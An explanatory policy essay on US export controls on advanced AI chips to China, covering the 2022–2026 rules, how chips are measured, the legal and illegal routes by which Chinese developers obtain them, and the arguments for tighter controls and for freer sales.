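# How foreign AI developers' use of export-controlled chips shapes chip export-control policy

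## Which chips are restricted, and when their use is legal

Since 2022 the United States has barred companies from sending the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China without government permission. There is growing evidence that Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, build models on those chips anyway. Some Americans who follow the subject take this as proof that the government must tighten the controls, while others take it as proof that the controls do not work. Part of the disagreement comes from assuming that someone must have broken the law if a developer used a restricted chip, when quite often the use did not involve anyone breaking the law.

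An export control is a rule that forbids sending an item abroad, or to certain users or for certain uses, without government permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on chips under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and permits particular exports by issuing licenses. BIS reviews some license applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it rejects them unless the applicant has an unusually good argument. In this debate, a restricted chip is one that needs a US license to be sent to China, though the same chip may be legal to own or rent in Japan.

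### Why training takes thousands of chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. To train it, a developer runs data through the model, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats the process. Nearly all of the arithmetic consists of steps in which two numbers are multiplied and the result is added to a running total. The chips in dispute, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, do many more of these steps at once than an ordinary computer processor, completing hundreds of trillions every second.

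One chip is still far too slow for the largest training runs. In January 2025, BIS set 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold above which it would control the weights of unpublished models, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). NVIDIA's data sheet (2023) for the H100, probably the best-known chip in this debate, lists a speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in the data. Without it the speed is half as high, as NVIDIA notes in another edition of the sheet. At that speed, one H100 would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, and ten thousand would need just under four months. Real training runs take longer because chips lose much of their theoretical speed to waiting and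 moving data around. Doing part of the work on 8-bit numbers can at most halve the time.

Training also depends on how fast data moves between chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model in training, so developers split the model over many chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. Nvidia links neighboring H100s at 900 gigabytes per second. A developer who wants to train a leading model therefore needs many chips close together, with fast connections between them. Governments restrict the hardware because a cluster of ten thousand chips, which fills a building and draws a lot of power, is easier to control than an algorithm that can be sent by email.

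### Why US rules reach chips made in Taiwan

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but does not manufacture them. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC makes the H100, according to the hardware seller PNY's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU*. A chip could therefore go from a Taiwanese factory to a Chinese data center without entering the United States. The US government claims authority over such a chip through the foreign direct product rule, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*.

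Whether the rule covers a chip depends on how the chip was made and where it is going. A chip meets the production test if it is the "direct product" of certain controlled technology or software, such as chip-design tools, or if it was made in a plant where even one "major component" is itself a direct product of such American technology. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing machines. Because advanced chip factories depend on American equipment at several steps, practically every leading AI chip meets this test, whoever designed it.

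A chip meets the destination test if the seller knows that it is going to a listed country. It also meets the test, wherever in the world it is going, if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its chain of ownership) is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip that meets both tests is "subject to" US export regulations, but whether it needs a license depends on how powerful it is, who wants it and what for.

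US jurisdiction also continues after the first sale. The regulations cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers inside a country, so a Malaysian company that buys H100s legally and ships them on to Shenzhen violates them too. The rule also covers chips designed in China. In 2023 BIS told chip factories to treat an order from a Chinese company as a warning sign if the chip would have high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips use) and more than 50 billion transistors, criteria the H100 easily meets.

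### How BIS measures a chip

BIS needed a number that would sort AI chips from ordinary ones without naming products. The number it settled on is total processing performance, or TPP. The definition is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies it by 2 because manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations. The speed on the data sheet already includes this doubling, so in practice one can just multiply that speed by the bit length of the numbers. Because the formula includes bit length, a chip gets no advantage from a slow rating at high precision or a fast one at low precision.

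Nvidia lists the most powerful H100 at 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That is again the sparse figure, and BIS counts only dense calculation, so the speed is halved to 1,979. Multiplying by 8 bits gives 15,832. The 16-bit figure gives the same result (989.5 × 16 = 15,832). Forgetting to halve is an easy mistake because Nvidia prints the sparse speeds, and it doubles the result to 31,664. A slower H100 that plugs into a standard server slot comes to 12,104.

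The main threshold in the 2023 rule is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 falls under the same control if its "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimeters has a density of 6.7, so it needs a license. BIS added this test to stop buyers from wiring together more of the smaller chips instead. Companies could export a middle band of weaker data-center chips to China after notifying BIS and waiting for a 25-day review, and the rule was more lenient on consumer chips.

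Almost all the chips in the debate belong to two generations of Nvidia products, Hopper and Blackwell. Hopper includes the H100, the H200 (an H100 with more and faster memory), and two versions for the Chinese market, the H800 and the much weaker H20. Blackwell, the newer generation, includes the B200, B300, GB200 and GB300, all faster than any Hopper chip. The A100 and its version for the Chinese market, the A800, are older than both generations.

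### The rules from 2022 to May 2025

The first restriction came in a letter on August 26, 2022, in which the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export the A100 and the then-forthcoming H100 to China, Hong Kong or Russia, according to the company filing quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). Nvidia estimated that up to $400 million in sales was at risk, according to McGregor (2022), in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*.

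The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned the restriction into a general rule on October 7, 2022. In *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), it gave China's military modernization, weapons design and mass surveillance as its reasons. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links on its A100 and H100 but left their AI arithmetic essentially alone, so it could legally sell the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. The companies that bought them got a large part of what the rule was meant to deny them.

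The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap a year later. National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains that the revision of October 17, 2023 stopped using the speed of the links between chips as a test and relied on calculating power and performance density. The H800 had about the same calculating power as the H100. BIS said it made the change because some chips below the old limits "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability". The rule was due to take effect on November 17, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the controls on its main data-center chips, including the H800 and A800, applied immediately, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Chinese customers such as Tencent and ByteDance lost more than three weeks in which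 they might have stocked up, as TechNode's *US tells Nvidia to immediately cease AI chip exports to China* (2023) also reported.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the license requirement to the whole world, with exceptions, in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Eighteen partner countries, including Japan, Britain and Taiwan, would face almost no limits. China and other arms-embargoed countries stayed under the existing restrictions. For everyone in between, the rule set quantity limits. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a license. Morrison Foerster note that the White House equated this to roughly 1,700 advanced chips, which matches the figure for the H100 (26.9 million divided by 15,832 is 1,699). At full speed, the 1,700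 H100s that BIS regarded as harmless would take almost two years to perform 10²⁶ operations.

Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the compliance deadline of May 15, 2025, the Trump administration told enforcement officials to ignore it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and demoted dozens of countries to second-tier status. BIS promised to repeal it formally and write a replacement. The repeal seems to have been long delayed, if it happened at all. In late August 2026, BIS regulations still required a purchase order with every license application for AI chips, a requirement introduced by the Diffusion Rule.

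In May 2025 the United States dropped its attempt to ration chips to most of the rest of the world, but it did not loosen the controls on China. Those controls rest on the 2022 and 2023 rules, and a February notice in the Federal Register (2025) had confirmed that their license requirements remained in effect.

### Which countries the rules cover

In debates about these controls, "foreign developers" nearly always means Chinese developers, but the rules cover more countries. Since 2023, BIS has required export licenses for countries on three lists, which it groups by type of concern: general national security, missile technology, and US arms embargoes. In an October 2023 filing, NVIDIA (2023) listed Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam among the newly covered countries, and Israel as exempt.

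Under the 2023 rule, BIS presumes that it will approve sales to a Saudi or Vietnamese buyer, but that it will refuse sales to the arms-embargoed countries, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and to the foreign offices of companies from those countries. China is the only embargoed country with a large industry of companies that train leading AI models, so the controls affect China most. The Gulf states were already on these older lists when BIS extended the chip license requirement to the lists in 2023, out of concern that chips sold in such countries would move on to China.

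### Six ways to come by a restricted chip

A developer in China could have gained access to a restricted chip in at least six ways, and the same machine can be legal or illegal depending on the month it shipped.

| How the developer got the use of it | Within US law | Against US law |
|---|---|---|
| Bought it before the ban | A100s shipped before August 26, 2022 | Passing them on to a new owner in China afterwards without a license |
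| Bought a weaker, permitted version | A800s and H800s shipped before October 23, 2023; H20s before April 2025 | The same chips shipped later without a license |
| Had a license | In any period, within the terms of the license | Breaking the terms, or getting the license with false statements |
| Rented it abroad | In general, until the rule of November 2026 | Work that the provider knew to serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence |
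| Owned it through a foreign subsidiary | Chips bought outside the listed countries before November 17, 2023, and kept there | Chips bought since then without a license |
| Received it by smuggling | Never | From the day the chip first needed a license |

The dates of chip releases and export bans help show how a chip could have reached China. Nvidia was still calling the H100 "forthcoming" when the first ban arrived in August 2022, so Chinese companies can't have stockpiled H100s at home before the ban. H100s inside mainland China therefore point to a license or to smuggling, as do Blackwell chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2024. H800s don't, because Chinese companies could order them legally for much of 2023. The controls restrict shipping a chip and passing it on, but they don't restrict running a chip that was bought lawfully, so a cluster of H800s bought legally that year is still legal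 to run in 2026.

After the 2023 revision, Nvidia designed another permitted version, the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under one of the lower limits. It sold the H20 in China until the U.S. government began requiring a license for it in April 2025. The presumption of denial kept licenses for stronger chips scarce until a 2026 policy created a way to license the H200.

The law changed most for foreign subsidiaries. Before November 2023, a Chinese company could set up an office in Singapore, for example, buy H100s there and train its models on them, and it needed no license as long as the chips stayed there. The Bureau of Industry and Security cited press reports of this practice when it changed the rule. Since November 17, 2023, a seller has needed a license if it knows that the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the chips are going. Because the rule depends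 on what the seller knows, a seller deceived by a front company that looks unrelated may not be in breach, though the people behind the front company may well be.

That change left a gap. A Chinese company's Japanese subsidiary now needed a license to buy a thousand H100s, but it could still rent that many from a Japanese owner without one. Renting usually involves no export to license, because no chip crosses a border when a customer logs in to a computer. BIS recognized the problem in 2023 and asked cloud companies for comments, including on how they might tell that a customer was training a powerful model, but it did not write a rule at the time.

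The law already covered some rentals, however. Older "catch-all" provisions require a license for almost any item when the seller knows of certain dangerous end uses. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes a May 2025 policy statement in which BIS applied these provisions to chips that train AI models. A data center would have needed a license to knowingly train a model for Chinese military intelligence, but not to train a chatbot for a Chinese internet company, at least until November 2026.

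That leaves smuggling, or more broadly diversion, which means moving a chip from its declared buyer or destination to one that the rules forbid. In a typical scheme, smugglers would declare a buyer in a country that needs no license and then send the servers on to China. Diverting a chip has been illegal since the date that chip was restricted. Along with the exporters and middlemen, the developer who receives the chips may also be breaking the law, because US regulations forbid anyone to buy or use a controlled item while knowing that it was exported unlawfully. American prosecutors may not be able to do much about a company in Hangzhou or Beijing that breaks this rule.

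## The case for tighter controls

Members of both parties in Congress, several Washington think tanks and one leading American AI developer, Anthropic, want the government to tighten the controls. They don't dispute that Chinese developers get hold of restricted chips, as a White House official said of Moonshot in July 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House*. They think the chips got through because the controls have holes, and that the holes are worth closing. Their argument has four premises, and it fails if any one of them is false:

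1. Computing power limits what an AI developer can build.
2. Chinese chips are not yet good substitutes for American ones, which is why Chinese developers go to such trouble and expense to get the American ones.
3. The US government can close the gaps that those developers use.
4. The military and economic stakes justify the cost of closing them.

### Computing power as the limit

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay from May, gives the fullest statement of the claim about computing power. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese developers, calls access to chips the most important ingredient in AI and attributes most past gains in capability to developers using more computing power. It also argues that the developer with more chips tends to pull ahead on methods, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, which also take chips. This is its answer to the common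 objection that a shortage will push Chinese researchers to find cleverer methods. Dmitri Alperovitch, of the think tank Silverado, went further in testimony to Congress in April. He expects the first country whose AI systems meaningfully speed up their own improvement to gain an advantage "that may never be closed".

Some Chinese scientists agree that they are short of chips. The Washington think tank FDD quoted three of them in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee (FDD 2026). Lin Junyang of Alibaba saw at most a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company will be Chinese within five years, because of the gap in computing power. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI thought the gap between China and the United States might be widening, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent named production capacity as the main bottleneck. All three work for companies that Washington is trying to hold back, so their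 agreement is some evidence of a shortage. But chief scientists have reasons to ask for more chips in any case, and American developers also complain of a shortage.

The quality of Chinese models fits the premise less easily. Anthropic itself estimates the American lead at "at least several months", which is not much if computing power decides nearly everything and China has so little of it. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese developers getting around the chip controls and also practicing distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In a joint report published in November, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) likewise found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. If so, chips are only part of what separates the two countries, and chip controls would not directly address distillation. Anthropic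 replies that distillation also takes a minimum amount of computing power, though it doesn't say how much. The premise therefore depends on how much worse a Chinese model would be if its developer had fewer American chips and everything else stayed the same.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

Advocates of tighter controls agree that Huawei, which makes the leading Chinese AI chips, makes too few of them. David Feith (2026), a former national security official now at the Hudson Institute, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, about 1 to 2 percent of the U.S. total of 6.89 million. Anthropic cited another analysis, which estimated that Huawei's total processing performance would be 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Feith added that Huawei's latest chip still lags Nvidia's H100, which dates from 2022.

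Chip counts are less certain than these percentages suggest. In *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, a report from April 2026, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party repeated an official estimate that Huawei could make at most about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. FDD Action's *Strengthening Export Controls* (2026) reports that two experts briefing an advocacy group the same day said Huawei shipped about 800,000 chips that year. Part of the difference may come from chips that were not made in China. The committee also reports that TSMC made nearly three million chip components for Sophgo, a Chinese company that passed them on to Huawei. Even by the higher count, Nvidia shipped about six Blackwell chips for every Huawei chip, and the Blackwell chips were better.

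Supporters of tighter controls also point out that Chinese companies go to great lengths to use Nvidia chips, which they would be unlikely to do if they had a good domestic alternative. In March 2026, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The committee cites press reports that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, arranged to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, in a project costing more than $2.5 billion.

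This shows that the domestic chips are inferior today, but they may not stay that way. Opponents of the controls say that the controls are driving China to improve them. Feith and the FDD Action experts answer that Beijing's push for self-sufficiency is older than nearly all the controls, and Feith points out that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without any comparable American restrictions. These are good reasons to doubt that the controls caused the push, but the controls could still have sped it up. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that the controls' success depends on keeping Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC from offering a viable alternative. It therefore matters how fast those two companies can raise the number and quality of their chips.

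### Whether the gaps can be closed

The favorite precedent among supporters of tighter controls is the restriction on lithography machines, which print the tiny features of a chip. Since 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, has kept the most advanced of these machines out of China. The Select Committee notes that China still can't produce 5-nanometer chips at scale. Washington and its allies restricted the next-best machines only for some Chinese factories, and China's share of the Dutch manufacturer ASML's sales of those machines rose from 26 percent in 2022 to 70 percent in 2024. The committee concludes that controls work when governments impose them early and on a whole country.

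This may apply only partly to chips. One company makes nearly all the lithography machines, and even the older ones cost about $100 million each, fill dozens of freight containers and need constant servicing. Chips are small, and smugglers can buy them in many places. When Anthropic argued for stronger rules in 2025, it mentioned smugglers who hid processors in a prosthetic baby bump and packed others with live lobsters.

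Several of the gaps, though, were in the rules, and the government can close those by writing new ones. According to Feith, one gap was apparently an accident. The Biden administration had made the restriction on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries part of the AI Diffusion Rule. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May 2025, subsidiaries in places like Malaysia could apparently buy Blackwell servers, until BIS issued a clarification on May 31, 2026. On November 16, the Commerce Department issued a rule against remote access by Chinese AI companies. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), chairman John Moolenaar called the rule "an important step."

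Closing one gap in the controls helps only to the extent that developers can't replace the lost chips by other routes. Epoch AI, a research group, observes that the incentive to smuggle grew each time Commerce tightened the rules, in October 2023 and again in April 2025. The Select Committee makes the same point in the title of its report, that Chinese companies buy what they can and steal the rest. The November rule would therefore probably lead some companies that rent chips to turn to smugglers. How much of the lost supply they can replace depends a good deal on how many investigators are looking for these other routes.

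### What the stakes justify

The military argument rests on China's policy of military-civil fusion, which puts commercial technology at the army's disposal. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that chips bought for commercial work "can be redirected to serve the People's Liberation Army" (Senate Banking Committee, *Senators Banks and Warren Urge Commerce Secretary Lutnick to Suspend or Reconsider*, 2026). DeepSeek is the usual example. In a January 2026 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) cited Chinese military procurement records as evidence of the company's military ties. The committee also said that Nvidia had earlier given DeepSeek ordinary technical support because nothing public marked it as a military contractor. If the committee is right, sellers cannot reliably tell civilian customers from military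 ones.

Anthropic gives the example of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find weaknesses in software and combine them into attacks. It argues that if a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. Anthropic thinks closing the gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Senator Jim Banks speaks in broader terms of a "second cold war" and "a moral fight" (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Speaks at Hill and Valley Forum on AI Race*, 2026).

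Tighter controls would also mean lost sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, according to the Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). The FDD Action experts respond that American companies and allies would buy every chip Nvidia can make, so selling fewer to China costs it little revenue. The Select Committee adds that making chips for China uses scarce memory and factory capacity that American customers need. Both arguments hold while supply is short, but they would be much weaker if supply exceeded demand.

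The military case for tighter controls depends on whether the restricted chips add much to what the Chinese armed forces could do without them. Running a published DeepSeek model takes far fewer chips than training it did, and export controls are unlikely to deny the armed forces those few. The controls therefore matter militarily only if they stop or delay the development of such models.

### Whether smuggling shows that the controls work

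Supporters of the controls often treat evasion as proof that the controls are working. FDD Action argued that "Evasion proves controls matter", because China would not need a black market if it could buy openly. Feith listed the smuggling, along with complaints from Chinese executives and the Chinese government, as "signs of a policy that is biting". Leland Miller, of a commission that advises Congress on China, saw "an enormous desperation" for advanced chips in the Super Micro case, according to Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026).

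Smuggling shows that Chinese developers want American chips and can't get all they want legally, but it doesn't show how much the controls reduce their supply. Developers would still smuggle if they could get nearly every chip they wanted a few weeks late and at a markup. Similarly, cigarette smuggling shows that taxes raise the price of cigarettes, but not how much they reduce smoking. A very large volume of chip smuggling counts somewhat against the controls, because effective controls would leave few of these chips in China.

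Some supporters of the controls also see smuggling as evidence that the controls are being undermined. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security judged that smuggling had probably reached a scale that "significantly undermines" the American effort. The Select Committee concluded that the thefts show both that China is "increasingly desperate" and that "deterrence is failing". Both can be true, since scarcity raises the reward for smuggling while weak enforcement lowers the risk. An opinion piece in CyberScoop similarly attributed the trade to profit and too few resources for enforcement. A rise in smuggling might therefore come from either cause, and a rise in indictments might only mean that prosecutors are working harder.

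Feith quotes Epoch AI's estimate that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The middle figure of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power, implying a total of roughly two million H100-equivalents. Although that is a lot of smuggling, China's total is small compared with estimated American output for 2026 alone, which is 6.89 million B300-equivalents, each much more powerful than an H100. This comparison supports the claim that the controls reduce China's computing power far more than smuggling increases it. Some of the difference would exist without controls, however, because, as Anthropic says, Chinese developers also lack the revenue and capital to buy on an American scale.

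However, Feith notes that the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell H200s to China, and by April none had arrived. Companies desperate for chips would presumably have bought them. Feith suggests that Beijing may have wanted its companies to use Huawei chips, or that some companies were holding out for Blackwells, but he allows that they may already have been getting better chips through smuggling, rentals and purchases abroad. If the last explanation is right, the controls were closer to a nuisance than a barrier for those companies.

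Beijing's complaints are weak evidence of whether the controls work, because advocates can read both complaints and dismissals as support for the controls. Feith takes the complaints as a sign that the controls hurt. Anthropic notes that Chinese officials and state media also call the controls futile, and it suspects them of trying to influence American policy.

A more modest version of the inference holds up. Craig Singleton, one of the FDD Action experts, said that Congress should judge the controls by whether they create "strategic friction" for Beijing and buy time for the United States. An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief similarly argued that, despite the smuggling, the controls "impose a large differential cost" on Chinese AI development. Smuggling is good evidence of friction, since buyers would not otherwise need to pay middlemen and set up front companies. But policymakers can't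 easily tell from it how much time the friction buys, and they would need to know that to decide whether the controls are worth tightening.

### Wider bans or more enforcement

Tighter controls can mean stricter rules or stronger enforcement, and the Select Committee wants both. It wants Congress to restrict the sales and rentals that were still legal in April, and separately to raise penalties, add staff at BIS and the Justice Department, and require security features in exported chips that help detect diversion. Anthropic also asks for tighter rules and bigger enforcement budgets. CNAS's 2025 paper focuses on smuggling, which is already illegal, so it is mostly about enforcement.

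Enforcement has many weaknesses. The FDD Action experts said that BIS lacks technical capacity, that insiders have little reason to report violations, and that companies often treat civil fines as a cost of doing business. Supporters of wider bans can reply that even perfect enforcement would not stop legal sales. The Associated Press reported that US chipmakers have approval to sell about 880,000 of their less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. That is more than Epoch AI's middle estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025, though the approved chips may not all be delivered and some may be weaker than an H100.

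Some supporters of new laws want to preserve existing controls rather than ban more. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) describes his AI OVERWATCH Act as writing the administration's existing chip controls into law, so that a later administration could not simply drop them. Moolenaar made the same case for legislation in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *ICYMI* (2026), and said that policy has to "differentiate between types of chips". After the Super Micro indictment, Banks and Warren asked Commerce to pause and review all licenses for advanced Nvidia chips bound for China and for Southeast Asian countries including Malaysia and Singapore. They reasoned that if Nvidia could not stop customers in Southeast Asia from diverting chips, it could hardly police the use of chips it ships directly to China.

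Strictly enforcing the rule for H200 sales can also amount to a ban. The rule requires certification that the chips will not serve military purposes, which is hard to give honestly if any Chinese company may end up working for the army. In the January letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP urged Commerce to enforce that requirement rigorously even if it ended H200 exports to China "altogether".

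## The case for freer chip sales

Others conclude from the same smuggling and rentals that the controls fail, or that they hurt the United States more than China. Nvidia makes this case most persistently, and President Trump and several of his officials accept much of it. Hardly any of them want to sell China every chip. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, his written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Huang (2026) argued that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, but also that Americans should always get the most advanced chips first. Trump makes a narrower argument. Davis (2026), summarizing a Wired report in *Trump Backs Limited AI Chip Sales to China Despite Security Concerns*, writes that Trump argues limited sales keep Beijing dependent on American technology, while White House officials say that Blackwell and the newer Rubin chips remain off-limits.

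Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project and has no evident stake in chip sales, goes further than either. In *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, he rejects the idea that AI is a weapon, or that its development is a race with a finish line. He compares the chip controls to the US government's attempt to restrict cryptography exports in the 1990s, which it gave up under pressure from business and civil society. He thinks the internet is more secure as a result, and that American companies lead the market. The comparison is more useful for judging the harm to industry than for judging whether controls can work, because chips like the H100 can't be copied the way encryption software can.

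Huang has billions of dollars at stake. The Straits Times' *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (2026), an opinion column, said that no American had argued harder for selling AI chips to China. Huang resigned in November 2026 amid a scandal over his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore customer at the center of a congressional inquiry into diversion. He returned 11 days later at Trump's urging. These are good reasons to check his arguments against facts from other people, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

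### Whether determined buyers get the chips anyway

The simplest argument is that a ban that doesn't keep the chips out only costs American companies sales. It helps this argument that the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates, in *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China.

Oddly, Huang spent years denying the leaks. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). That December he told an audience at a Washington think tank that one of Nvidia's data-center machines weighs two tons, draws 200,000 watts and costs $3 million. He added that he "really would love to see" someone smuggle it, according to the transcript in CSIS's *NVIDIA’s Jensen Huang on Securing American Leadership on AI* (2025).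 At those figures, 1.5 gigawatts would run 7,500 such machines, worth $22.5 billion. Much of the real total is probably older and smaller equipment, but that is still a large amount for Huang to have missed. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate that he did believe smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips in them.

Huang had already made another claim that the ban wasn't working, reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (May 2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Chinese scientists' statements that they are short of chips, and with the prices that smugglers can charge.

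The premise depends on how many chips Chinese developers get now, compared with how many they would buy in an open market, and on how much extra cost and delay they face. The number of smuggled chips alone is not enough to judge this. Even if smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, as Epoch AI's middle estimate implies, an open market might have brought in several times as many.

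### A protected market for Huawei

Huang argues most often that restricting chip sales to China helps Huawei. Chipmakers improve by selling chips, because revenue pays for the next design, factories make fewer defective chips with practice, and customers find faults and write software. If Washington keeps Huawei's best competitor out of China, Huawei gets customers it would otherwise have lost and can use the revenue and experience to compete abroad. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, used this argument to defend the return of H20 sales in July 2025, saying they would deprive Huawei of a huge market share it could use to scale up and compete globally.

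Huang cites 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, as a precedent. He said Huawei had about a billion Chinese phone users to itself, grew large by serving them, and then exported its equipment to the countries in China's Belt and Road program. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G", he told House committees on December 1, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

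Huawei's position in AI chips differs from its earlier position in 5G. While it was building its 5G business, it could have its best chips made by TSMC in Taiwan. The US government cut off that supply in 2020, and Huawei has depended mainly on Chinese factories since. How much Huawei gains from Nvidia's absence therefore depends on whether it is short of customers or factory capacity. If it already sells every advanced chip it can get made, shutting Nvidia out of China brings it higher prices but few extra sales. Supporters of the controls believe that capacity is the limit. John Moolenaar, in a letter published by the House Select Committee on China, doubted that China could produce Huawei's 910C chip at scale, "or even at all". Supporters of freer sales can answer that investors build factories years ahead, and build more when they expect Nvidia to stay away.

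Huang also told the CSIS audience that China's semiconductor industry was doubling every year while the rest of the world's grew by 20 to 30 percent, and that at those rates it "doesn't take long to catch up". How long it takes depends on the starting point, and Feith's figures put Huawei's 2026 output at no more than about 2 percent of the American total. An industry that started there and doubled every year would need a little over eight years to catch up with one growing at 25 percent. American AI chip output is growing much faster than 25 percent a year. In the forecast Anthropic cited, Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's halves in a year.

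The argument that controls create a market for Huawei is also in tension with the argument that they leak. Every Nvidia chip smuggled into a Chinese data center is a sale Huawei didn't make there. If determined buyers could get all the Nvidia chips they wanted, the controls would not create much of a market for Huawei. Both claims can be true if they apply to different buyers. Leading AI developers, with money and foreign subsidiaries, might get Nvidia chips while banks, telephone companies and local governments settled for Huawei's. That would be about the worst result for Washington, because the controls would fail to restrict the developers they target and still supply Huawei with customers.

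### Dependence on American technology

Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, the company's programming system, and hundreds of software packages built on it. A developer with years of CUDA code would have to rewrite and retest much of it to move to Huawei's chips. Huang told the CSIS audience that half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese and that China is "way ahead" in open-source models. If those researchers have to work on Chinese chips, he argues, they will build a complete set of chips, software and models and export it. A company in Brazil that adopted a Chinese model tuned for Huawei chips would then have a reason to buy the chips too.

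Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick put the aim more bluntly on CNBC in July 2025, saying the United States should sell enough to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Louis-Vincent Gave, head of the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's approach to a drug dealer's, according to an Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in the same story that China will develop its own chips "one way or another". He expects that to take many years and thinks selling chips in the meantime just gives China a boost.

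Whether chip sales would keep China dependent on Nvidia depends on whether, and for how long, Chinese developers with plenty of Nvidia chips would put off moving their software to domestic ones. Individual companies probably would, since rewriting code is expensive and Nvidia's chips are better. But dependence gives Washington power over China only if Washington might one day stop the sales, which would itself be an export control. The US government has cut off one chip after another since 2022, so a prudent Chinese buyer would now keep a second supplier even if Nvidia's chips were freely available. The commercial argument is stronger, because Nvidia benefits when Chinese programmers improve CUDA software, whether or not anyone ever uses China's dependence as leverage.

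### Research money and allies

Huang describes a "flywheel" in which sales abroad pay for research, the research keeps American chips ahead, and that lead brings more sales. He doesn't think Nvidia can replace the Chinese market by growing elsewhere.

Whether the lost sales reduce research depends on whether Nvidia is short of customers or chips. The FDD Action experts pointed out that while chips are short, other customers will buy whatever China doesn't. Nvidia seems to be managing without China for now. Huang said in May that the company's forecast included no Chinese revenue, and EconoTimes reports that H200s shipped to customers based in China brought in less than 1 percent of data-center revenue in the quarter ending in July. Huang's own principle that Americans should get the best chips first, and more of them, implies that Chinese buyers should wait while supply is short.

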